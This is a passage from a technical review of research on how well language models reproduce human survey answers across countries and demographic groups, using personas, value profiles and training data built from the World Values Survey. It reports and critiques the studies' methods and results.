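Forecasting came closest to the human distributions for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. Claude did about equally well with all three framings that name a country. Forecasting came closer than the persona in all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in seven for Claude.

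The gains are modest. Forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini scored slightly higher, but it gave a usable answer to only 79.0 percent of the forecasting questions, compared with 96.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Gemini refused most often in Arabic.

The prompts' wording may have made the forecasts less accurate. Under every framing, the instructions told models to pick the option that "best matches your view" if unsure. That suits a question about a model's own opinion, but it conflicts with a request to predict someone else's.

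### Where country cues made the answers worse

Qwen's forecasts for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the survey than its default answers, with alignments of −0.020, −0.030 and −0.012. About a quarter of its answers for these countries improved and about 40 percent got worse, often on questions about trust, democracy and corruption. GPT-5.4 improved for all three countries, but by no more than 0.025. Forecasting helped GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen the most for Jordan.

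The results fit Tao and colleagues' findings for Jordan and Finland. When a model's default answers are far from a country's, even a rough idea of the country brings them closer. If they are already close, the model has to change the right few answers by the right amount. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar differences between countries better than small ones.

Just switching to the local language made three of the four models slightly worse. Liu and colleagues found that the local language usually helped, but they asked for percentages instead of a single answer.

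The effect of country cues also depends on the subject. Forecasting helped all four models most clearly on religion and science, where GPT-5.4 and Qwen both had an alignment of 0.187. Qwen's forecasts were slightly worse than its default answers on democracy and government (−0.014) and on trust and institutions (−0.022).

Models built for a particular language did not do better than general-purpose ones. Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, averaged −0.022 when forecasting for the three Arabic-speaking countries, compared with 0.114 for GPT-5.4. Airavata, a Hindi model, scored 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude but well below GPT-5.4 (0.093) and Gemini (0.108). Jais has only 8 billion parameters, so its low score may reflect its size more than the value of training on Arabic text.

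### Demographic personas in Singapore

A demographic persona can describe a narrower group than a country prompt, which treats everyone in a country alike. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (April 2026), Tan, Liu and colleagues tested how well models predict these groups' answers. They used the WVS data for Singapore, with 2,012 respondents and 214 questions, and told models to answer as a typical Singaporean who is, for example, "Chinese, Buddhist". They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the group's most common answer.

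On 49 of the 214 questions, every demographic group in Singapore had the same most common answer. The groups disagreed most on religion and least on trust and social ties. Some differences were large. When asked how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor, people aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5 on a ten-point scale, while those aged 65 and over most often chose 10.

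GPT-4.1 was right 57.4 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues then trained seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters on data covering 50 groups, each defined by sex, age, ethnicity or religion alone, or by sex together with one of the others. They tested the models on 48 new combinations of age, ethnicity and religion, so a model might learn about Chinese people and Buddhists separately and then have to predict the answers of Chinese Buddhists.

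Training raised average accuracy on the new groups from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. Sailor2-8B, a model for South-East Asian languages, improved from 35.6 to 72.0 percent, well above GPT-4.1, while Phi-4-mini improved only from 42.7 to 45.6 percent.

This shows that a small model can learn a lot from one country's survey, but it is weaker evidence that the models learned to combine attributes. The new groups consist of the same respondents as the training groups, answering the same questions. A model could get many answers right by learning Singapore's most common answer to each question and ignoring the persona.

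The correct answers for small groups are also uncertain. Tan and colleagues included groups with as few as 30 people, where a few different respondents could change the most common answer. They report that the gap between the two most common answers is unrelated to group size, and take this as a sign that small samples did not distort the results. But the same gap is weaker evidence of which answer is really the most common in a group of 37 than in a group of 300.

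Training on numerical answers made little difference to the models' written replies. Another language model judged whether these replies or GPT-4.1's better matched the group's values, and training raised the models' win rate by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Several of the changes were not statistically significant.

Before training, the open models were better at predicting the answers of young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans than those of older people, Malays and Indians. On average, training reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 24.0 to 17.9 percent of the best group's accuracy. But Tan and colleagues conclude that training increased the inequality in the size of the errors.

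That conclusion depends on using a relative measure. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the average error before training was 0.313 of the scale for the worst-predicted group and 0.232 for the best. After training, these errors were 0.215 and 0.145. The error fell for every group, and the gap between the worst and the best narrowed from 0.081 to 0.070. But because the errors were smaller, the gap as a share of the largest error rose from 26 to 33 percent.

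### Demographic personas in the United States

While Tan and colleagues asked about groups, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues tested in February 2026 whether personas help a model predict individuals' answers (*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*). They took 2,596 American respondents from wave 7 and 31 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and elections. For each respondent, they wrote a persona from up to eight attributes: sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. They then compared the model's answers with and without the persona across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

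The closeness score in the table is 1 when the prediction exactly matches the person's real answer, and it is lower the further the prediction is from that answer on the scale.

| Method | Exact matches | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.3% | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B, no persona | 37.0% | 0.621 |
| Llama-2-13B, persona | 36.6% | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, no persona | 39.1% | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B, persona | 39.8% | 0.627 |

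The persona, which gave eight facts about each respondent, made no significant overall difference for either model. Without it, the model gets the same prompt for every respondent and has to predict what Americans in general would say.

The persona had little effect on most questions but a larger effect on a few. For example, it helped both models predict people's confidence in the United Nations. Results for small groups were erratic. Among four farm owners, the persona lowered Llama's share of exact matches from 41.1 to 38.7 percent and raised Qwen's from 33.6 to 39.5 percent. A simulation that needs realistic farmers could easily be wrong about them without the overall score showing it.

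Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models. But it agrees with the result from Chen and colleagues, whose lookup table predicted individuals better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with a demographic persona.

How a developer words the persona also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of persona prompt on 100 Pew questions, using answers from groups of Americans defined by sex and ethnicity. The best of the five models tested, OLMo-2-7B, had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.14 from the survey answers when the prompt stated the identity directly, as in "You are a Hispanic woman", and 0.12 when the prompt presented the same facts as answers in an interview. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. Two larger models did worse than random because they put nearly all their probability on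 one answer, although one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, was good at identifying each group's majority opinion.

### Knowledge and stereotypes

A model whose answers move closer to the survey may contain accurate information about the population, or it may be applying a stereotype that happens to match the majority. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people say religion is very important to them. A model that contains this figure and a model that treats everyone there as devout will both answer "very important" if each can give only one answer, so they will get the same score. The scoring method of Wedgwood and colleagues therefore can't distinguish them, and neither can a test based on a group's most common answer. A researcher has to ask for percentages or look at the probability the model gives each option.

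Stereotypes tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and hide the differences within them, and both errors are measurable. When Durmus and colleagues named Russia in their prompt, for example, the model greatly overstated how many people there disapprove of sex between unmarried adults. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that existing kinds of prompts still produce answers that are much too uniform.

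GPT-5.4's forecasts were less accurate on questions where a country's general reputation is a poor guide. They correctly put Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average on religiosity and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it, but a person who had never seen a survey could probably have guessed this. The model greatly overestimated trust in institutions in India and missed that it is far above average in China. It also predicted that people in Argentina and Colombia are slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, when they are less optimistic. It appears to have learned a good deal about religion in these countries but much less about how people there see their institutions.

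Stereotypes are easier to see in free text. When Lutz and colleagues had models write self-descriptions, those for Black personas often mentioned strength and resilience, and those for Middle Eastern personas often mentioned faith. When the models switched out of English, they were almost always playing Hispanic people. Using the interview format, or a surname such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of a label, reduced these patterns, even though the model could still infer the person's background. But some surnames associated with Black Americans misled the models into describing people living in France.

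### Predicting a population's answers and advising a user

The question "How would someone from Egypt answer?" calls for a prediction about a population, which researchers can check against survey data. A user who says "I am from Egypt" is stating a fact about themselves and isn't asking the model to adopt the views of most Egyptians, so a model that barely changes its opinion in response is not necessarily failing. Wedgwood and colleagues present their alignment scores as descriptions and take no position on whether a higher score is better.

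*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to the prompt made the advice from all three models more collectivist.

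Jeripity Venkata also concludes that the advice was still too individualist for most countries, by 0.76 points on average, and too collectivist for Japan. These comparisons with the WVS are doubtful, because a rating of 3 for advice is not equivalent to a survey average rescaled to 3. The question numbers also seem to be wrong. The paper gives Q75 for gender roles and Q45 for divorce, but in the wave 7 questionnaire Q75 is about confidence in universities and Q45 is about respect for authority. If the survey averages came from those questions, the results are weak evidence of whether the advice matched local values.

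Adapting advice to a country can do harm when the advice concerns facts. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models assessed a friend's depression as more severe and recommended a therapist more often when the symptoms were described in English than when they were described in Chinese. Telling the model to answer as an average person in China also affected the assessments, though the effect depended on the model. Local attitudes to therapy may be a good reason to raise the subject differently, but they don't change how severe the friend's depression is.

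But if the model ignores the country, everyone gets advice based on its mostly Western default values. A developer can avoid both problems by having the model treat information about a population as information about the user's surroundings. If an Egyptian woman asks whether to take a job abroad, the model can mention that her relatives may object and help her prepare for that conversation, without assuming she agrees with them. If her own view matters to the answer, the model can ask her.

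## Writing profiles from a respondent's own answers

A model given only a demographic persona has to predict what a 52-year-old Catholic woman thinks about divorce. If an interviewer has already asked her, a developer can put her answer in the profile instead. The data file stores that answer as a number, which the developer can turn into text in several ways.

### One respondent in three formats

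The table shows five answers from an invented respondent in two common formats. The statements imitate those in IndieValueCatalog, and the descriptors those in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, a May 2026 paper by Axel Abels and colleagues in Brussels.

| Question and scale | Code | Statement | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in people (1 = most can be trusted, 2 = need to be very careful) | 2 | I think one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. | You are careful with people you don't know, which doesn't make you unfriendly. |
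| Importance of God (1 = not at all, 10 = very) | 9 | God is very important in my life. | You give God a very important place in your life, without necessarily following religious teaching on every subject. |
| Divorce (1 = never justifiable, 10 = always) | 7 | I think divorce is usually justifiable. | You find divorce justifiable in most cases, which need not extend to other moral questions. |
| Incomes (1 = make more equal, 10 = greater incentives) | 3 | I think incomes should be made more equal. | You would like incomes to be more equal, without necessarily wanting the state to run the economy. |
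| Competition (1 = good, 10 = harmful) | 2 | I think competition is good. | You see competition as good for people, whatever you think of large companies. |

In the third format, a language model combines the answers into one summary, for example: "She is devout but makes up her own mind on moral questions. She keeps strangers at a distance. She wants incomes to be more equal, though she sees competition as healthy."

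A list of statements can cover the whole interview, and anyone can trace each line back to a question. These statements no longer distinguish a 9 from a 10, but a finer list could. The main drawback is length, because the model has to infer how some 240 separate facts fit together. GPT-4o may have been bad at this in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

A descriptor also covers one answer, but part of the sentence is meant to stop the model from inferring too much. The developer writes a descriptor for every answer option and can then assemble a profile of any respondent. Two people who gave the same answer get the same sentence. Writing descriptors is practical for ten questions but laborious for 250, so such a profile normally leaves out most of the interview.

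A summary is shorter than a full list and can express a tension between answers, such as a devout woman's acceptance of divorce. But it discards the numbers and adds interpretation. The model inferred from two answers that the invented respondent makes up her own mind on moral questions. She never told an interviewer this, and someone who reads only the profile can't tell that it wasn't one of her answers.

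### Testing a profile on questions it doesn't contain

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, measured how much of an interview remains after a model summarises it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write profiles of 480 WVS respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries, using prompts guided by sociology. One prompt covered the person's background and 13 others covered the survey's subjects. Each prompt gave the model a role, such as a sociologist of religion, and a list of fields to fill in. For religion, the fields included the strength of the person's faith, their beliefs and practices, and what they think religion is for. The researchers instructed the model to leave out the original questions and answers.

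The researchers then gave each profile to a model and had it fill in the same questionnaire. The model reproduced 90.8 percent of the person's answers overall, with 98.9 percent for corruption and 98.1 percent for religion, but only 78.5 percent for economic values. The scoring rule was lenient, counting "agree" as the same answer as "strongly agree" and, on a ten-point scale, merging 1 to 4, 5 and 6, and 7 to 10. So for about one economic question in five, the profile did not preserve even the person's rough position.

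A model can do well on this test by copying from the profile. To test whether the model could predict answers, Wang and colleagues removed the profile's section on one topic and had the model answer questions on that topic from the rest of the profile. Both tests concern individual people.

| Profile format | Same questions | Held-out subject |
|---|---|---|
| Summary guided by sociology | 90.8% | 57.4% |
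| List of statements | not reported | 52.1% |
| Invented life story | 69.2% | 54.5% |
| Questions and answers pasted in | not reported | 53.0% |

A developer who tested only on the profile's own questions would expect about nine correct answers in ten but get fewer than six in ten on a new subject. The last two formats had only 60 respondents, so their scores are less certain.

Wang and colleagues don't report a score for always picking the most common answer, a method that beat every untrained model in Jiang and colleagues' main tests. Without that score, we can't tell whether 57.4 percent reflects much knowledge of the individual.

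The summary's advantage over the list of statements also depended heavily on the country. It averaged 10.4 percentage points in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, but 2.7 points in the other eight countries and only 0.1 in Egypt. Wang and colleagues suggest that summaries help most where people's values are more varied and conflicting. The model may also interpret Western respondents better, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

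Removing a section doesn't remove every clue to its answers. For example, the background section still states the person's religion when the model answers questions about faith. Leaving out the background section lowered accuracy on held-out subjects from 57.4 to 54.8 percent but barely affected the test on the same questions.

In a further test, simulated versions of eight respondents debated whether to accept newcomers into their community, and two other models rated how well the arguments matched each profile. The summaries averaged 92 out of 100, the life stories 88 and the lists of statements 81. The two judges contradicted each other on how well the style of speech suited the person's age and background. Gemini 3 Pro gave the summaries 64 and the life stories 17, while ChatGPT 5.2 gave the summaries 37 and the life stories 67. The ratings compare a speech with a profile, so they don't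 measure whether the real person would have argued the same way.

Another way to keep the profile separate from the test is to test it on later answers. The WVS can't provide these because it interviews new people in each wave, but the Dutch LISS panel questions the same people repeatedly. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, wrote profiles from panel members' answers before 2023 and tested them on the same members' answers from 2023. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 and 500 people. Exact matches are measured for individuals, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is measured for the whole sample.

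| Information given to the model | Exact matches | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a written summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Background, summary and the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

With all this information, the divergence fell by 42 percent, but the model matched only about five more answers in every hundred. The same profiles can therefore seem very useful for studying a population but nearly useless for learning what one user thinks. Adding the original answers to the summary improved both measures, which suggests that the summary had left out relevant details.

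### Simulating a population from real respondents

Abels and colleagues aimed only at populations. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes a descriptor for every possible answer to the ten items of the Inglehart–Welzel map.
2. The researchers draw real respondents from a country's sample and combine each person's ten descriptors into a profile.
3. A model receives one profile and one new survey question, and the researchers record the probability it gives each answer option.
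4. They average these probabilities over all *N* profiles:

$$P(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p(r \mid q, \pi_n)$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the *n*th profile, *q* is the question and *r* is an answer option. If one profile makes "agree" 90 percent likely and another makes it 30 percent likely, the simulated population of two agrees 60 percent of the time. Because the profiles come from real people, they preserve the combinations of answers that people in the country gave to the ten items.

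The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-5.4 down to small open-weight ones, on 35 questions outside the ten items. They chose nine countries and territories at the edges of the map and added the United Kingdom. The error is the gap between the simulated and real national averages, divided by the length of the scale. An error of 0.108 on a ten-point question means the simulated average is off by about one point.

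The paper's appendix gives the errors for each country, averaged here over the 12 models. The generic prompt asked for a typical human's answer.

| Country or territory | Generic prompt | Country prompt | Demographic persona | Value descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Iceland | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.097 |
| Sweden | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
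| Japan | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Taiwan | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| Colombia | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.108 |
| Puerto Rico | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.159 | 0.117 |
| Moldova | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Ghana | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.121 |
| Jordan | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| All ten | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.108 |

Value descriptors gave the lowest average error in every country and for every model. The error ranged from 0.098 with GPT-5.4 to 0.126 with Qwen3.5-9B. Overall, value descriptors cut the error by 30 percent compared with a country prompt and by 22 percent compared with a demographic persona. They also made the results more even across countries. Jordan's error exceeded the United Kingdom's by 0.089 with the generic prompt and by 0.039 with value descriptors.

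Abels and colleagues report the largest gains for populations that appear less in training data. This is true relative to the generic prompt, with the error falling by 0.089 for Ghana and 0.038 for the United Kingdom. Relative to the country prompt, however, the error fell most for Iceland (by 0.060), because naming Iceland had made the answers worse, much as naming Finland did in Tao and colleagues' test.

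The comparison favours value descriptors because only they use answers from real people in the country. The survey already contains the answers to these 35 questions, so the simulation is useful only for questions outside the survey. A statistical model trained on the same ten answers would be a stronger baseline than a country prompt, but the paper doesn't include one.

Several test questions are also similar to items in the profile. The profile covers the importance of God, abortion, homosexuality and petitions, while the test questions cover the importance of religion, divorce, suicide, boycotts and demonstrations. The descriptors reduced the error on most questions, so this similarity can't explain the whole gain, but questions on a subject with no related item in the profile would be a harder test.

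The age of the data may matter too. Neither Ghana nor Moldova took part in the 2017–2022 round, so their answers must be older. If opinions there have changed since, a model that accurately reflects current opinion in Ghana would lose points, while profiles based on the old interviews would not.

The researchers also varied the method to see which parts mattered:

- **Raw answers as examples.** Showing the model a respondent's ten questions and answers, without turning them into descriptors, gave clearly larger errors.
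- **Nationality.** Leaving out the country made demographic personas and raw answers much less accurate, but had only a modest effect on value descriptors. The ten answers apparently convey much of what the model would otherwise infer from the country's name.
- **Hedging.** Errors rose when the instructions for writing descriptors didn't warn against broader inferences, for example that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative in general. It made no significant difference whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptors.
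- **Sample size.** Accuracy improved quickly over the first few profiles and then levelled off, so a developer can get most of the benefit without simulating a thousand people.
- **Individual items.** All ten items helped on average, but not everywhere. The post-materialist index improved the results for Japan and Sweden and made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

### Widening the answers without moving the average

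Even with value descriptors, the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones. A common remedy is to raise the model's temperature setting *T*, which makes its less likely answers more likely by changing each probability $p_k$ to a value proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. This usually changes the average answer as well as the spread, so correcting the spread can introduce an error in the average.

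Abels and colleagues add a factor that cancels the change in the average:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \exp(\beta r_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the number of the answer option, and a computer searches for the $\beta$ that gives the new distribution the same mean as the old one. A negative $\beta$ shifts probability towards the low end of the scale and a positive one towards the high end.

For example, the question about joining boycotts has three options: 1 ("have done"), 2 ("might do") and 3 ("would never do"). If a model gives these options 2, 88 and 10 percent, and the developer sets *T* to 2, the first step is to take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. The correction then uses a $\beta$ of about −0.145, which reduces an option's weight by 13.5 percent for each step up the scale.

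| | Have done | Might do | Would never do | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 88% | 10% | 2.08 | 0.11 |
| Temperature alone | 10% | 67% | 23% | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| Temperature and correction | 12% | 68% | 20% | 2.08 | 0.31 |

The variance nearly triples either way, but only the corrected version keeps the mean at 2.08.

The researchers chose the temperature for each question by fitting it on all the other questions, where they could compare the spread of the model's answers with that of real people's. The corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. The method therefore needs real answers to some questions, though not to the one a developer wants to simulate.

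The correction leaves any error in the mean unchanged and adds no information about who holds which opinion. It makes the simulated population less uniform by making answers less certain, but it doesn't make the profiles more distinct from one another.

Lowering the temperature, by contrast, increased the error in the national averages for every kind of prompt, which counts against the common practice of recording only the model's most likely answer.

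### Choosing which answers to include

The ten map items are the same for every question, but other answers may be more useful for a particular one. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of choosing five answers for a profile. They used WVS data and general social surveys from the United States and Germany, with 20 test questions per survey and six Llama and Qwen models. Before choosing the answers, they removed variables that were variants of one another, so that a profile could not contain the test question in different words.

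Two of the methods were purely statistical. One picked the five answers that correlated most strongly with the test question, and the other picked those that a random forest, a standard prediction algorithm, relied on most. Profiles built with either method matched the population's answer distribution better than profiles whose contents a language model had chosen. The models' choices also varied across repeated runs. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study, selected the same top question in only 58 percent of them.

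But a developer needs people's answers to the test question to calculate correlations. For a new question, the closest available substitute is a similar question from an existing survey, which Fröhling and colleagues recommend using.

They also found that profiles worked better on questions that divide people than on questions where nearly everyone agrees. This appears to contradict Jia and colleagues, who found profiles most accurate on questions where answers varied little. Wang and colleagues likewise report lower accuracy on subjects where answers varied more.

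Most of the conflict probably comes from the difference between matching a population's answers and predicting an individual's. When nearly everyone agrees, individuals are easy to predict, but personal details can lead the model away from the common answer and make a simulated population look too divided. When a question splits people evenly, a model without profiles tends to give every simulated respondent the same answer. Profiles can bring the overall split much closer to the real one, even if the model often gets individuals wrong.

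### Personas with no respondent behind them

Greco and colleagues, whose results on WorldValuesBench came up earlier, used the survey's questions without using any respondent's answers. They defined ten variables, such as religiosity, national pride and trust, and generated a persona for every possible combination of levels. Three variables have four levels, six have three and one has two:

$$4^3 \times 3^6 \times 2 = 93{,}312$$

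For each combination, gpt-oss-20B invented a name, age, occupation and country, wrote a short biography, and explained how each of the ten values shows in the person's daily life.

Since every combination occurs once, a quarter of the personas are "not at all happy" and half believe that people can't be trusted, regardless of how common those answers are in reality. A very religious persona is as likely to find acts such as abortion always justifiable as never justifiable. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations may be rare or implausible and plan to reweight them.

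The invented biographies are also skewed by age and country. Almost 99 percent of the personas are between 30 and 49 years old. The model placed 17.5 percent of them in the United States and 8.7 percent in Poland, but only 0.3 percent in Kenya. It chose each country after receiving the values, so the distribution of countries partly reflects which values it associates with which nationality.

On WorldValuesBench, the personas' agreement with real demographic groups averaged 0.79 out of 1 when every group counted equally and 0.81 when larger groups counted for more. These scores measure agreement only at the group level, and no persona corresponds to a real person whose answers it could be checked against. The scores are also hard to interpret, because personas with evenly spread values may give evenly spread answers, which did fairly well on the pooled version of this test.

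A set like this is better suited to controlled experiments. A researcher can change one value, such as religiosity, keep the other nine fixed and see how the model's answers change. To simulate a population, the researcher would first need to weight the personas by how often each combination occurs among real respondents.

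## Generating training data from survey answers

A profile affects a model only while it is in the prompt. To change how a model behaves by default, a developer has to train it on examples, and raw survey answers make poor examples. Suppose a Brazilian woman tells an interviewer that she would never join an unofficial strike. A model trained on the question and her answer learns to pick "would never do" when asked that question again. It gets no practice at advising a factory worker whose colleagues are about to walk out, which is how the subject would come up in a conversation with a chatbot. Her answer also doesn't include her reasons, so the model can't learn whether she fears losing her job or dislikes confrontation.

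### Rewording the questions

An early solution was to make many versions of each question. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) paired each of 50 WVS questions on seven subjects with a culture's average answer, defining each culture by its language. Average answers from Jordan and Iraq represented Arabic culture, and those from Mexico and Argentina represented Spanish culture.

GPT-4 then reworded the questions. A program compared each new version with the original, dropped it if the meaning seemed too different, and swapped some words in the remaining versions for synonyms. The 50 questions, each with five sentence patterns and two versions of each pattern, gave 500 new examples per culture. Each new question kept the answer to the original.

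Li and colleagues used the generated examples to train a separate version of GPT-3.5 for each of nine cultures, at a cost of about $6 each. They tested the models on 59 datasets, mostly for detecting offensive language, hate speech and similar content. On average, the trained models scored 8.1 percent higher than the original GPT-3.5 and about the same as GPT-4. Doubling the number of generated examples to 1,000 made the results worse.

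The 500 examples still contain only 50 answers per culture, so they add no information about what people there value. Some of the rewordings also changed the question. One WVS item is about whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, and an accepted rewording is about bringing "vanity" to one's parents. The model then learns to attribute the second goal to people who reported the first. Fifty people compared 100 pairs of sentences and rated their similarity at 4.6 out of 5 on average, but the average could easily be that high even with a few such errors.

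The tests also have little to do with values. One task, for example, is detecting spam in Turkish, which reveals little about what Turks think of women in politics. Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 often declined to judge a sentence without more context, while the trained models gave a clear verdict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice in giving short, definite answers.

### Adding stories and encyclopedia articles

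Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of training on newer models in *From Surveys to Narratives*, with much less encouraging results. For each of ten cultures, they trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on the reworded WVS data, then tested every adapter on offensive-language data from every culture. Survey training slightly lowered the average score of all three chat models they tried, versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

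If an adapter has learned something specific about Korea, it should do better on Korean texts than the other nine adapters do. The researchers measured this with a distinctiveness score:

$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Here $M_{j,i}$ is the result of culture *j*'s adapter on culture *i*'s texts. The score is 1 if each culture's adapter gets the best result on that culture's texts. Llama scored 0.76 after training on the WVS alone. Its Spanish adapter did best on eight of the ten test sets, including the Arabic, Bengali and English ones. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter's result was 42 percent of the Spanish adapter's.

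Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on survey data alone makes cultures more alike. Their measure can't show this, because ten identical adapters would tie for best and score a perfect 1. A low score instead shows that training on a culture's survey answers did not reliably help with that culture's texts.

They then added Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that apply them. In one story, a woman texts a friend before visiting and asks when he would like her to leave, and the question is whether this is acceptable in Britain. The table shows distinctiveness (D) and the score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics.

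| Training data | Llama: D | Llama: MMLU | Gemma: D | Gemma: MMLU | Qwen: D | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.76 | 42.8 | 0.81 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 68.3 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 49.0 | 0.80 | 47.1 | 0.90 | 68.2 |
| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 50.4 | 0.83 | 55.2 | 0.94 | 67.5 |
| All three | 0.76 | 52.6 | 0.73 | 64.9 | 0.86 | 67.3 |

Adding NormAd narratives to the WVS data improved distinctiveness in all three models. Adding Wikipedia narratives raised Llama's score slightly and lowered the scores of the other two. The abstract nevertheless states that both kinds of narrative consistently improve distinctiveness. Combining all three sources was never better than using the WVS alone.

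Training on survey data alone lowered Llama's MMLU score by 2.6 points from its original 45.4, while adding narratives raised it above the original score. The researchers see the drop as interference with factual knowledge, but much of the change may be in how the model gives its answers. In a version of Llama without chat training, the adapter for American answers lowered the MMLU score from 35.1 to 23.0, while the one for Bangladeshi answers raised it to 48.7. Opinions from Bangladesh are unlikely to have taught the model subjects such as biology. When the researchers trained the chat version on NormAd alone, 72 percent of its MMLU answers were unusable.

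The two papers also disagree about whether attitudes predict behaviour, though both cite the same 1981 chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna. Li and colleagues cite it for the idea that people act in line with their opinions, and Adilazuarda and colleagues for the gap between opinions and actions. Fazio and Zanna argue that attitudes predict behaviour better when they come from direct experience. An answer about divorce from someone who has been through one would therefore be a better guide to advice than the same answer from someone who has never thought about it, but both answers get the same survey code.

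### How PLURAL turns answers into conversations

In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues released PLURAL, which replaces the survey question with a request that a user might really make. Its examples are preference triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. The process has five steps:

1. **Regroup the questions.** The joint EVS/WVS file stores each item separately, even when interviewers asked several together. The researchers put these items back together, which gave 59 question groups. A model that sees how a person rated family, work and leisure side by side can tell more about their priorities than it could from one rating.
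2. **Keep the prescriptive groups.** These concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. The researchers excluded descriptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and personal beliefs and practices, such as how often someone attends religious services. This left 41 groups.
3. **Choose the respondents.** They drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
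4. **Write the triplets.** A language model received one person's demographic details and their answers to one question group. It wrote five situations in which that person might ask for advice, each with a reply that fits the answers and a reply that contradicts them. The researchers picked the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so that no single model's habits would dominate.
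5. **Lengthen the replies.** The first drafts were too terse for a chatbot, so a second prompt expanded each one while keeping its position.

One triplet is based on a survey answer from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The prompt describes two recent accidents at a factory and asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety. The preferred reply advises against striking and recommends reporting the problem to the authorities, while the dispreferred reply argues for the strike. A model can learn much more about giving advice from this triplet than from the survey answer alone, but the model that wrote the triplet supplied much of that detail. The respondent gave a general answer to an interviewer, who didn't ask what she would do after two accidents in a month.

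Some of the choices required judgement. Two of the researchers sorted the question groups independently and agreed on about 80 percent of them. They kept 35 groups that at least one of them had called prescriptive, then added six more after discussion. None of the 20 countries is Arab, and only Zimbabwe is in sub-Saharan Africa.

The sample of 100 also matches a country's demographics better than its opinions. In simulations, moving at most 5 percent of a sample to a different demographic group was usually enough to match the country exactly. But with 100 people, the margin of error for a single answer is about 10 percentage points, and an opinion held by 1 percent of a country would be missing from more than a third of such samples.

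The design yields at most 20 × 100 × 41 × 5 = 410,000 triplets, so the total of about 500,000 that Agarwal and colleagues give must be too high. The training files are consistent with the lower figure. They contain between 17,400 and 18,884 triplets for each of the five countries in the main tests, after the researchers removed long prompts and set aside 5 percent. If the other countries are similar, the whole dataset has roughly 385,000. A total of 500,000 would fit 25 countries, but the paper lists only 20.

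### What the checks on the data show

Agarwal and colleagues first tested whether the triplets still differ between countries as the survey answers do, using 500 respondents from Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple classifier given a person's survey answers identified the right country 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They then converted each person's preferred and dispreferred replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and averaged the differences between them. The classifier was right 78.0 percent of the time when given these averages.

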